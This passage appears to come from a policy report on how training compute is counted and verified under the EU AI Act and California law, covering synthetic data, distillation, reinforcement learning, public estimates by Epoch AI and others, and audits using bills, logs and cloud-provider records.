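Developers often train on synthetic data, meaning text that another model generated. Generating it can take more compute than training on it. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best trillion to train a new model of the same size. Each generated token requires a forward pass, so generating them all takes 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 operations. Training on the trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^24. The Commission counts both the generation and the training, because the developer couldn't have selected the best samples without generating the rest. The total of 1.04 × 10^25 is just over the Commission's threshold.

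If the developer published the dataset, however, 8 × 10^24 of those operations would not be counted. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. That concern is reasonable for data collected from the web, but the exemption also lets a company lower its count by publishing its own data shortly before training on it. Casper and colleagues suggest denying the exemption to anything the developer itself released within the previous six months.

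Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out all reusable synthetic data, partly to avoid treating a company that makes its own data differently from one that buys it. They acknowledged that Recital 111 of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and the Commission followed the recital. Its rule applies regardless of who generated the private data, though a company that buys a dataset may have no way of knowing how many samples the seller discarded.

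Counting methods differ most on distillation, in which a developer trains a model, often a smaller one, to imitate a more capable "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and the student took 8 × 10^24, including the operations used to generate its training data with the teacher. The Commission leaves out the teacher's training, so the student is below the threshold. Casper and colleagues would include it if the teacher wasn't already open, which would bring the student's total to 2.08 × 10^26, or 26 times as much. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that learned some of its reasoning from another of the company's models.

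Each approach has an awkward result. The Commission's rule lets a student inherit many of the teacher's abilities without the compute that would trigger a review, while under the alternative a model small enough to run on a phone could count as a frontier model because of its teacher. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably work out how much of a teacher's training compute a student's abilities represent. For a student like this one, the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is probably more useful than any counting rule.

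### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model uses 2P operations to write each token of an attempt at a task and 6P to learn from it. Some methods use another 2P to run a fixed reference copy of the model, which keeps the new version from drifting too far. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts all three, for a total of 10P per token. *Planner-R1* (2025) relies on a common software tool that measures only the learning step, so its figure counts only the 6P.

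That choice can decide whether a model crosses a threshold such as 10^25 operations. If pre-training took 8.2 × 10^24 operations, counting only the learning steps of reinforcement learning adds 1.2 × 10^24, for a total of 9.4 × 10^24. The fuller count of reinforcement learning adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.02 × 10^25.

The gap grows when the model needs many attempts to produce one worth learning from. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts the rejected attempts too, so ten tries at a problem take 20P operations per token before any learning begins. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues calculate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move in its practice games and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so a count of the learning alone would miss more than 99 percent of the compute.

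The attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning are data it produces privately for its own training, so the synthetic data rule in the Commission's annex should cover them, including the rejected ones, though the annex doesn't mention them by name. The annex exempts the training of reward models, which score the attempts, but the exemption doesn't address the compute used to run them. SB 53 includes "computing for" reinforcement learning, which is probably broad enough to cover generating the attempts, though a developer could argue otherwise.

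These details mattered less when post-training was a tiny part of the total. Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20 percent for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model from 2025. In *Thomson*, two stages of reinforcement learning took 2.0 × 10^23 operations, compared with 2.5 × 10^23 for the continued pre-training before them. The reinforcement learning figure includes 2.6 × 10^22 operations on lines labelled "LaJ", apparently for a language model acting as judge.

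### Merged and modified models

Developers can also combine several models into one by averaging their parameters. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations, makes four copies, and gives each copy another 1.2 × 10^25 operations of specialised training. Each copy then has a total of 7.2 × 10^25. If the developer averages the four copies, the merged model's total is 1.08 × 10^26, counting the shared base once and adding each copy's extra training, as Erben and colleagues recommend. The Commission says that the compute used to produce all the combined parameters should count.

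Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission about how to count operations when a developer uses existing models as the starting experts in a mixture-of-experts model. For ten models of 10^25 operations each, they suggest using the largest single figure, 10^25, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They concede that a developer could exploit this to hide compute. Under the Commission's rule, the total would be 10^26.

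Counting rules also differ when a company starts from another company's model. Suppose one company publishes a model it trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The Commission's rule on existing parameters points to a total of 1.1 × 10^26 for the new model. Casper and colleagues would count only the second company's 2 × 10^25, since the original was an open resource.

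California's law is unclear on this case. Read literally, it could apply to the new model but to neither of the companies that made it. The model seems to meet the definition of a frontier model, which counts the original training run. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used 10^26 operations.

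### Cheaper operations and repeated ones

Halving the number of bits in each number makes it less precise but typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues support this because precision makes little difference to a model's abilities when the number of operations is the same. Switching to a shorter format therefore leaves the architecture-based estimate unchanged but can halve the chip time, so a verifier using the hardware-based formula needs to know which format the developer used. Assuming that Meta had used 8-bit numbers for Llama, at the same utilisation, would have doubled the estimate to between 8.3 and 9.4 × 10^25.

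Erben and colleagues also suggest that the 6 in the architecture-based formula could fall as low as 0.16 for experimental models that replace most multiplications with simpler operations. That number is hard to reconcile with their own rule, because they derive the number from the energy each operation uses, and an operation that uses a fortieth of the energy is still one operation. Removing every multiplication and keeping the additions would only reduce the 6 to 3.

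A larger problem for verifiers is that chips often do the same work twice. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory. Developers can save memory by deleting these results and recalculating them when needed, a technique called activation checkpointing. Repeating the whole forward pass once adds 2P operations per token to the usual 6P, so a run declared at 10^25 operations would require about 1.33 × 10^25 on the chips. If memory is so tight that the chips repeat the forward pass one and a half times on average, the figure rises to 1.5 × 10^25.

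The Commission and the Forum both leave out repeated operations, because repeating them saves memory but doesn't improve the model. This is sensible if the count is meant to measure capability, and including them would penalise developers with less memory. But if a developer declares 10^25 operations and a verifier measures 1.5 × 10^25 on the chips, the verifier can't tell from the totals alone whether the difference is repeated work or undeclared training. Casper and colleagues' rule would avoid this problem by counting every operation.

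Repetition doesn't explain the gap for Llama. The Llama Team did the main part of pre-training without activation checkpointing, and the utilisation it reports includes only operations that the model's design requires. If a developer instead counted every operation its chips performed, it would report a higher utilisation for a run with a lot of repetition, and the hardware-based formula would include the repeated work.

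### The European error margin

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. It also expects the developer to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. A reported figure of 9 × 10^24 could therefore mean a true count anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. A developer can be confident which side of the threshold its model is on only if its estimate is below about 7.7 × 10^24 or above about 1.43 × 10^25, where an error of 30 percent would not move the model across the threshold.

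The margin applies to the estimate and doesn't raise the threshold. If the Commission calculated 1.1 × 10^25 for the model reported at 9 × 10^24, it could still treat the model as over the threshold. But it would have more trouble showing that the developer had done anything wrong, because its figure would be only 22 percent higher than the reported one.

Few models will land in the uncertain range by accident, because a training run on the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would pass through it in about two days. But a model designed to stay just under the threshold will fall within that range.

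Because the margin is a percentage of the reported figure, it also leaves more room for error when the estimate is high than when it is low. Suppose the two formulas give 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25, the average gap Erben and colleagues found. If a developer reports the higher figure, the lower one is 29 percent below it and within the margin, but if the developer reports the lower figure, the higher one is 40 percent above it and outside the margin.

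The margin covers measurement errors, but many of the differences above come from the choice of counting rule. Casper and colleagues would therefore require reports to give a separate figure for each part of the work. *Thomson* comes close to this by listing the chips, time, peak speed and utilisation for each stage, so a regulator can recalculate the operations in any stage. For example, changing the largest stage's utilisation from 85 percent to 40 percent would reduce that model's listed total from 4.6 × 10^23 to 3.3 × 10^23 operations.

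## What outsiders can estimate from public information

Both formulas need inputs that the leading developers mostly keep secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI companies' openness, lists training compute among the subjects they disclose least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the index also added new questions and companies that year. Independent researchers fill the gaps with whatever they can find, such as an executive's remark, the size of a data centre, the price of a model or its test scores. Regulators can use the resulting estimates to decide which companies to question, and sometimes to show that a published figure is impossible, but can seldom use them to establish whether a model is above or below a nearby threshold.

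### Filling in the missing inputs

The research institute Epoch AI publishes such estimates in a database of more than 3,700 models. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, staff use the developer's own total if there is one. Otherwise they prefer the architecture-based formula, because the hardware-based one usually requires a guess about utilisation.

Their worked example of the hardware-based formula is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. The developer, OpenAI, reported that a version called iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of computing on V100 chips, but didn't specify the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, since a large company would probably have used them by then, which gives a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. It also assumed 30 percent utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is

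2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21

When a developer doesn't disclose chip-hours, researchers can sometimes estimate them from the cost of training. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided the known training cost by a cloud company's rental price to get chip-hours, and from those estimated that training took 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

Estimating compute from cost works less well when the cost is vague. After the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, Anthropic told him that the model wouldn't count as a 10^26-operation model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a note that Willison (2025) quotes. If the cost was $30 million, at $3 per H100-hour, Anthropic could have bought ten million hours. At 30 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, the run would have used 1.1 × 10^25 operations. If the cost was $60 million,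 at $2 per hour, with 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. Epoch AI's range for the model is almost the same, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, which covers nearly the whole gap between the European and American thresholds.

When several inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI runs a simulation that repeatedly picks a random value for each input from its plausible range and calculates the result, to see how widely the results vary. In a comparison of research and training spending, Epoch AI estimated that the Chinese company MiniMax spent between $5 million and $51 million on computing for its video model Hailuo 02, with a median of $18 million. To check the median, the analysts compared Hailuo's share of the company's training compute, about 40 percent, with its share of revenue, about 33 percent. The similarity of the two shares makes the median more believable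 but does little to narrow the tenfold range.

### Working backwards from the finished model

Researchers can also estimate training compute from a model's performance. For each of several standard tests, or benchmarks, Epoch AI plots the scores of models whose training compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve through them. It then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the score of the model whose compute is undisclosed. The estimate is the median across the tests.

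To test this method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and 90 percent of the errors fell between factors of 1.1 and 5.0. For Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model, the estimate from benchmarks was 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly concluded that the model exceeded the European threshold.

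The method also tends to overestimate the training compute of newer models. It assumes that a model turned compute into test scores about as efficiently as the models used to draw the curve, so any improvement in training methods looks like extra compute. Epoch AI reduces the problem by leaving out reference models that were less efficient than Meta's Llama 3 family. It didn't use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others, or for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores depend partly on how long they work on each answer.

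Outsiders can also estimate a model's size from its price and speed. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory and multiply by them, so a larger model is generally slower and costs more to run. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used such evidence to estimate that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. The price also includes a profit margin, which the researcher has to guess.

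The architecture-based formula requires both a model's size and the amount of its training data, and outsiders can infer very little about the amount of data from prices. Epoch AI points out that companies with many users have good reason to train a smaller model on more text, because the savings from running a smaller model make up for the cost of the extra training. Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are the same size, but Meta trained the first on about 2 trillion tokens and the second on about 15 trillion, so the second took more than seven times as much compute.

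### How much the estimates leave open

Epoch AI gives each record one of three confidence grades, based on its most uncertain input. A model with everything disclosed except utilisation can still get the top grade, because utilisation usually falls between 30 and 50 percent, which limits the error. An estimate that depends almost entirely on plausible guesses about chips and training time usually gets the lowest grade. *Estimation* gives GPT-4 as an example, since its hardware information was second-hand.

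For each grade, the table gives a range that should contain the true figure 90 percent of the time. It also shows how far an estimate must be from the American threshold of 10^26 for the whole range to fall on one side of it.

| Grade | 90 percent range | Below the threshold if the estimate is under | Above the threshold if the estimate is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
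| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Outsiders would need an estimate with the top grade to conclude that a run of that size exceeded the American threshold.

Few leading models have precise public estimates of their training compute. In a list of models as of mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 that had probably passed 10^25 operations. It labelled its estimates for nine of them "high-precision", and none of those nine models came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Eight of the 33 had no estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI included these eight mainly because they performed well and their developers had enough chips. It named another 22 models that it thought were below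 the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out.

Researchers who start from different evidence can also reach very different estimates. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI estimated 6.4 × 10^25 operations from benchmark scores. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, started instead from the computing clusters available at the time. Nesov assumed that a leading developer could train one model on 100,000 H100s for three months, at 40 percent utilisation and with 8-bit numbers. That comes to about 6 × 10^26 operations, and Nesov thought GPT-4.5 was probably a model of that scale. The two estimates differ by almost a factor of ten and fall on opposite sides of the American threshold.

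Even an accurate estimate may not match the total counted by law. Epoch AI's main compute figure covers pre-training and records fine-tuning separately, whereas European and Californian law count both. This difference mattered less when Europe was drafting its law, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99 percent of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Outsiders have even less information about the compute used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, because a finished model's size doesn't show how many attempts it made during reinforcement learning or how many samples its developer discarded.

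### DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 and reported that training it had taken 2.79 million hours on H800 chips. At $2 an hour, that came to about $5.6 million, which was surprisingly low for a model that competed with the best American ones. Some people suspected the company was hiding most of its hardware. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC in January 2025 that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which American export rules barred it from buying.

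DeepSeek's technical report contains enough information to compare the two formulas. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the architecture-based estimate is

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek attributes 2.66 million of the chip-hours to pre-training, which is 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds, so each chip must have completed about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. That rate is 35 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak or 17 percent of its 8-bit peak. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic and longer formats for the rest, so its utilisation was ordinary or even a little low, and the reported hours don't require unusual efficiency.

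The same calculation could have exposed a false claim. If DeepSeek had reported 500,000 GPU-hours for the same model and data, its chips would have had to run at 92 percent of their 8-bit peak. No large training run comes close to that, so at least one of the published numbers would have been wrong.

The check doesn't prove that the numbers are right. Anyone can count the model's parameters, because DeepSeek published them, but the amount of training data can't be recovered from the model. Training on twice as much data in the same chip-hours would have required the chips to run at 35 percent of their 8-bit peak, which is still believable, while four times as much would have required 69 percent, which is not. If the chip-hours are accurate, the run was probably below the European threshold, since even at half the 8-bit peak all 2.79 million hours would yield only 9.9 × 10^24 operations. But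 the chip-hours also come from DeepSeek, and if the company had understated both its data and its hours by the same proportion, the two estimates would agree just as well.

The check also can't show how many chips DeepSeek owned or how much it spent in total. The company reported training on 2,048 H800s, which it could have done with or without 50,000 other chips. It also said that its $5.6 million cost figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Much of the argument about that figure came from comparing the price of one training run with the cost of running an AI company.

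### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December, Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had been trained with less than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used for training. The statement gave outsiders a rare chance to compare their estimates with a developer's own account. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this information had a competitive downside but thought the issue had become too important to keep the information secret.

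Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 puts Claude Opus 4's training compute at 1.5 × 10^26 operations, with the lowest confidence grade and a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The estimate relied largely on comparisons with other models. Opus 4 was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI put at 3.6 × 10^25, and might have been similar in scale to the newest models from OpenAI and xAI. McCandlish's statement doesn't directly test this estimate, because Opus 4 came out in 2025. Even if it applied to Opus 4, a total below 10^26 could still fall within Epoch AI's range.

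Nesov's estimate was higher and covered later models in the series, some of which came out in 2026. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained the Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion thread, Nesov worked out the day after the disclosure which assumptions might have been wrong. The totals in the last two rows of the table follow from those assumptions, with three months of training at 40 percent utilisation, as in Nesov's earlier estimates.

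| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Hardware-based estimate | 3.2 × 10^26 | 7.9 × 10^25 |
| Architecture-based estimate | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The number format and the amount of hardware each change the hardware-based estimate by a factor of two. Nesov assumed 8-bit training because Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips were especially fast at it. Switching to 16-bit numbers alone reduces the estimate to 1.6 × 10^26, and halving the hardware as well brings it below the threshold.

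In the architecture-based estimate, a fairly small error in the model's size has a large effect on the result. Nesov assumes that training data grows in proportion to model size, so training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. Reducing the size from 650 billion to 450 billion parameters cuts the compute estimate roughly in half, and halving the data per parameter cuts it in half again.

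Nesov estimated the model's size partly from the price of using it. That estimate assumed Anthropic's chips ran at 60 to 70 percent of capacity when answering users, but Nesov now thinks 40 percent may be closer. Lower utilisation makes each parameter more expensive to run, so the same price and profit margin imply a smaller model. A wrong guess about utilisation when answering users can therefore distort an estimate of training compute.

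Nesov made these revisions to fit the new information, so they don't show which of the original assumptions were wrong. Training a model with 320 billion active parameters on the original 120 tokens per parameter would also take about 7 × 10^25 operations. The original 50,000 H100s, using 8-bit numbers, would have performed about as many if they had trained the model for three weeks instead of three months. Nesov also cut a forecast for a model that Anthropic had not yet begun to train, from 6 × 10^27 operations to about 1.5 × 10^27. One statement from the company was enough to lower the forecast by a factor of four, which shows how little other evidence there was.

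McCandlish's statement gives no totals for individual models, and people disagreed almost at once about which models it covered. backslashN, who started the thread, took it to apply to most of Anthropic's frontier models. Nesov pointed out that "most of the Claude models" would still be true if the largest, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26.

The statement doesn't explain how Anthropic counted the operations, either. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified on social media that the figure includes post-training, but synthetic data and distillation could still change the count a lot. Nesov suspects, for instance, that Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 partly by distillation from the larger Mythos 5. A count that included Mythos 5's training could put Opus 4.8 above 10^26 even if its own training was well below that.

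McCandlish is probably right that outsiders have tended to overestimate Anthropic's training compute, though the public evidence for this is mostly Nesov's estimate and the company's own statements. There are good reasons to expect this bias. Outsiders who estimate compute from test scores mistake better training methods for more compute, and McCandlish attributes many of Anthropic's recent gains to better methods. Those who estimate it from clusters often assume that a developer gives its main model as many chips as it can, but the developer may be using many of them for experiments or to answer users.

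### Using an estimate

Public information is most useful for deciding whom to question. Epoch AI built its list by checking new releases from companies with enough chips, the top of benchmark rankings, and the most popular large models available for download. A regulator could do the same and write to the developer of every model that might be over the threshold, including the 22 that Epoch AI couldn't rule out. An estimate that is ten times too high would lead, at worst, to an unnecessary letter and a reply.

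The letter should ask for the inputs that outsiders had to guess. They could then estimate Opus 4's training compute from its active parameters and training tokens by simple multiplication, instead of by comparison with other companies' models. Chip-hours and the number format would give a second estimate to compare with the first, as with DeepSeek-V3.

The number of chips a company has can rule out some figures for a model's training compute but not others. A developer with 1,000 H100s can't have completed 10^26 operations in three months, because even at peak 8-bit speed the chips would perform only 1.6 × 10^25. Epoch AI used similar reasoning to decide that most video models were probably trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. But a developer with hundreds of thousands of chips could have used either 5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^26 operations to train a model, so its chip count can't show that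 the lower figure is false. Satellite images and power records may reveal where a company's data centres are, but not which model the chips inside were training.

This is a problem because a developer trying to avoid a threshold would report too little compute, and the largest developers have the most spare capacity in which to hide the difference.

When an estimate is close to a threshold, whether the model is counted as reaching it can depend on the researcher's judgement. Inflection, an American start-up, said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24, below the European threshold of 10^25. But Inflection had reported 10^25 for the previous version, and the new one did better on a range of tests. Epoch AI therefore assumed that the company had used at least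 as much compute as before and raised its estimate to 10^25, exactly at the threshold.

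## What records and audits can establish

A regulator or auditor who can demand documents can get the number of parameters, the amount of data and the chip-hours from the developer's files, rather than inferring the model's size from its price. But the developer wrote most of those files, and once training is over it may have a motive to misstate the figures so that the model falls on its preferred side of the threshold. The auditor's best protection is that other companies keep some of the records for their own reasons, so a false figure would have to match their records as well as the developer's.

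### The paper trail of a training run

A large training run produces records whether or not the law requires them. Scheduling software assigns each job to a set of chips and logs when the job starts and stops. The compute provider meters chip-hours for billing. Engineers keep the run's settings in configuration files and save a copy of the parameters every few hours so that a hardware fault doesn't destroy weeks of work.

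| Record | What it helps to establish | Who controls it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster schedule | Which job had which chips, and when | Developer, or the provider if it runs the scheduler | Whether the job matched its label |
| Chip-hour log | Total time in use | Developer and provider | Useful operations per hour |
| Bill | Chip-hours paid for | Provider | What the chips were doing |
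| Power readings | When the chips were busy | Data-centre operator, electricity supplier | What kind of work it was |
| Configuration files | Model size, tokens per step, number of steps, number format | Developer | Whether the run really used those settings |
| Intermediate copies of the model | Model size, and progress by a given date | Developer | Runs whose copies the developer deleted |

Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^25 operations for a model it trained on 40,000 rented H100s, which puts the model under the American threshold of 10^26. The configuration file gives 500 billion active parameters, 16 million tokens per step and 1.5 million steps, so pre-training used 2.4 × 10^13 tokens. The architecture-based estimate for pre-training is 7.2 × 10^25 operations, and the developer attributes the other 8 × 10^24 to post-training.

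An auditor can check the configuration file against the dates of the intermediate copies. If the developer saved a copy every 10,000 steps, each interval should have taken 4.8 × 10^23 operations. At 39 percent utilisation, 40,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers need about 8.7 hours for that. Copies dated 4.5 hours apart would imply 75 percent utilisation, which is implausibly high, so there were more chips than the developer reported or fewer operations in each step. Copies dated 17 hours apart would suggest that half the chips were being used for something else.

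Dates on files are easy to change, so the auditor should compare them with the cluster schedule and, if another company stores the files, with that company's logs. To test whether each saved copy of the model was trained from the previous one, the auditor has to re-run part of the training.

Power readings are cruder evidence. A chip draws far more power when working than when idle, so the readings are good for exposing a false claim that a cluster was idle. But they are a poor measure of how much work a busy chip did, because power doesn't rise in proportion to operations.

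### From the bill to the declared total

The same developer rented its 40,000 chips for 100 days, and the provider billed it for 96 million chip-hours. At the H100's top 16-bit speed, the chips could perform 3.4 × 10^26 operations in that time. The auditor therefore can't conclude from the bill alone that the model is below the threshold, and asks the developer to account for every hour. The last column of the table gives the operations each block of time could have added to the model's training total at 39 percent utilisation.

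| Declared use | Chip-hours | Possible training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the final model | 58 million | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| An abandoned run | 15 million | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Answering users | 9 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Small experiments | 8 million | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Idle time and repairs | 6 million | 0.8 × 10^25 |

The chip-hours for the final model are consistent with the declared total. To reach 10^26, the developer would have needed another 2 × 10^25 operations, or about 14.5 million chip-hours. Only the abandoned run is large enough for the developer to have hidden that many operations in it alone, so the auditor examines it first. If the final model began from the abandoned model's parameters, the earlier operations count toward its total, which rises to 1.01 × 10^26. A model trained from scratch begins with random parameters and a very high prediction error, so the final model's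 first saved copy and the first page of its training log should show whether it started from scratch, if they are genuine.

The other entries could matter in combination. Falsely labelled experiments and user traffic would together provide 17 million hours. The auditor can compare the user traffic with revenue and with the number of tokens customers paid for. Idle time should reduce power use by as much as idling the whole cluster for about six days, though the drop is hard to see if a few chips at a time were idle throughout the hundred days.

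An auditor who has reconciled the hours still has to establish the utilisation. If the 58 million hours ran at 49 percent instead of 39, the final model used 1.01 × 10^26 operations, but the bill would be the same. The bill would also be the same if the developer used 8-bit numbers and declared 16-bit ones. To rule out either case, the auditor has to check the number of tokens per second in the training log and the settings in the configuration file, both of which the developer controls. A bill is therefore good evidence of the most computation a developer could have done, but the exact figure within that limit is only as reliable as the developer's own files.

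### What a compute provider can see

A developer's compute provider could do part of this work while the training run is still going on. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments use compute providers much as they use banks to fight money laundering. Providers would keep records, check what their customers declare, and cut off customers who break the rules.

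Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of large and small companies to find out what providers already know. Providers keep customers' names and addresses, but a determined customer can fake them. Billing data is "highly difficult or impossible" for a customer to alter. Providers also record power use and network traffic for maintenance, and some record how busy each chip's processing cores and memory are. They don't normally look at a customer's code, data or settings, and they design their services so that they can't.

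A provider can use this information to estimate compute in two ways. The simpler way is to apply the hardware-based formula with an assumed utilisation. The other uses counters built into the chips, which record how many instructions each chip has carried out. The counters remove the need to assume a utilisation, but the result is still an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model, because the provider can't tell which operations contributed to that training.

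An upper limit on a customer's compute is enough to clear almost every customer. Heim and colleagues calculate that 10^26 operations require around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation, and few customers rent close to that many. Their figure is too high, because at the chip's usual 16-bit speed such a cluster would complete about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. About 38,000 chips would reach 10^26 in the same time. A provider that screened only for customers with 60,000 chips would miss the developer in the example above.

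Telling training from serving is harder. Heim and colleagues expected pre-training to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy with little internet traffic, while a model that answers users exchanges data with them all day. They cite classifiers that sorted AI jobs by type with 95 percent accuracy in research settings, but think a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government. Reinforcement learning has since made the two harder to distinguish, because the model spends much of that stage generating text, as it does when it serves customers. The main difference the provider can still see may be that the text stays inside the data center.

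The scheme works worst for developers that own their data centres. Even a separate provider may be a close partner of the developer, as Amazon is of Anthropic and Microsoft is of OpenAI. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They suggest inspections, whistleblower schemes and, in the longer term, rules that separate the provider's interests from the customer's.

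A developer can also split a training run among several providers, none of which sees the total. Heim and colleagues argue that this is impractical if the threshold is just above the current generation of models, because the next generation will need about ten times as much compute and the developer would need more than ten large providers. This is persuasive for a model ten times over the threshold, but a model at 1.2 × 10^26 would need only two providers, each of which would see 6 × 10^25.

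Cloud providers would do better to track each customer's rate of computation as well as the total. Reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 1.3 × 10^19 useful operations per second. A provider could flag any customer working at that speed, even one that leaves after 45 days. Providers would then have to share information about their customers, which raises problems of confidentiality and competition law. They would also still miss a run that is slow at every site.

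The United States nearly adopted part of this scheme. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained very large models. The department had not finished the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the AI order behind it, including the instruction to report training runs. The rule would not have covered American developers. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required checks on them too, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

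### What Europe can demand

The European Union relies on the developer's own documents, which it has strong powers to obtain. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing resources used in training, such as the number of operations, as well as the training time and energy consumed. Under Article 91, the Commission can request this documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If the information is insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and require access to the model, including its source code.

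The documentation is less useful for cross-checking than it looks, because a developer that doesn't know its energy consumption may calculate it from the computing resources. The energy and compute figures will then agree even if both are wrong, so an auditor needs meter readings to check them.

The Act also excuses developers of open-source models from keeping this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, which usually depends on the compute threshold. A developer that wrongly places an open model below the threshold may therefore never prepare the documentation that would reveal the mistake. The Commission could still ask for the information, but it would first have to suspect a mistake.

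Article 91 requests go to the developer. The article doesn't mention compute providers, so the Commission may have to rely on the developer's copy of a bill instead of getting one from the provider that issued it. The Commission could sensibly ask the developer to authorise its providers to confirm their totals directly, as auditors ask companies to authorise their banks to confirm balances.

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, who writes from experience representing model developers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Developers whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions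 about Article 55, which covers duties such as testing models and securing them against theft.

According to Mätzler, the Office assumed in its requests that companies had already checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk. Training compute is the main numerical criterion, so a company that had checked properly would have an estimate ready. It is not publicly known whether the Office asked for these estimates or the logs behind them. Asking about compute could identify companies that don't accept they are covered, which questions about risk management would miss.

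The Commission can also fine a developer for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the model turns out to be below the threshold. Ignoring a request or refusing access to the model can lead to a fine too. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, and an honest estimate within the Commission's 30 percent margin would be hard to describe as either. There is no public sign so far of a fine over a compute figure.

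### California's auditors

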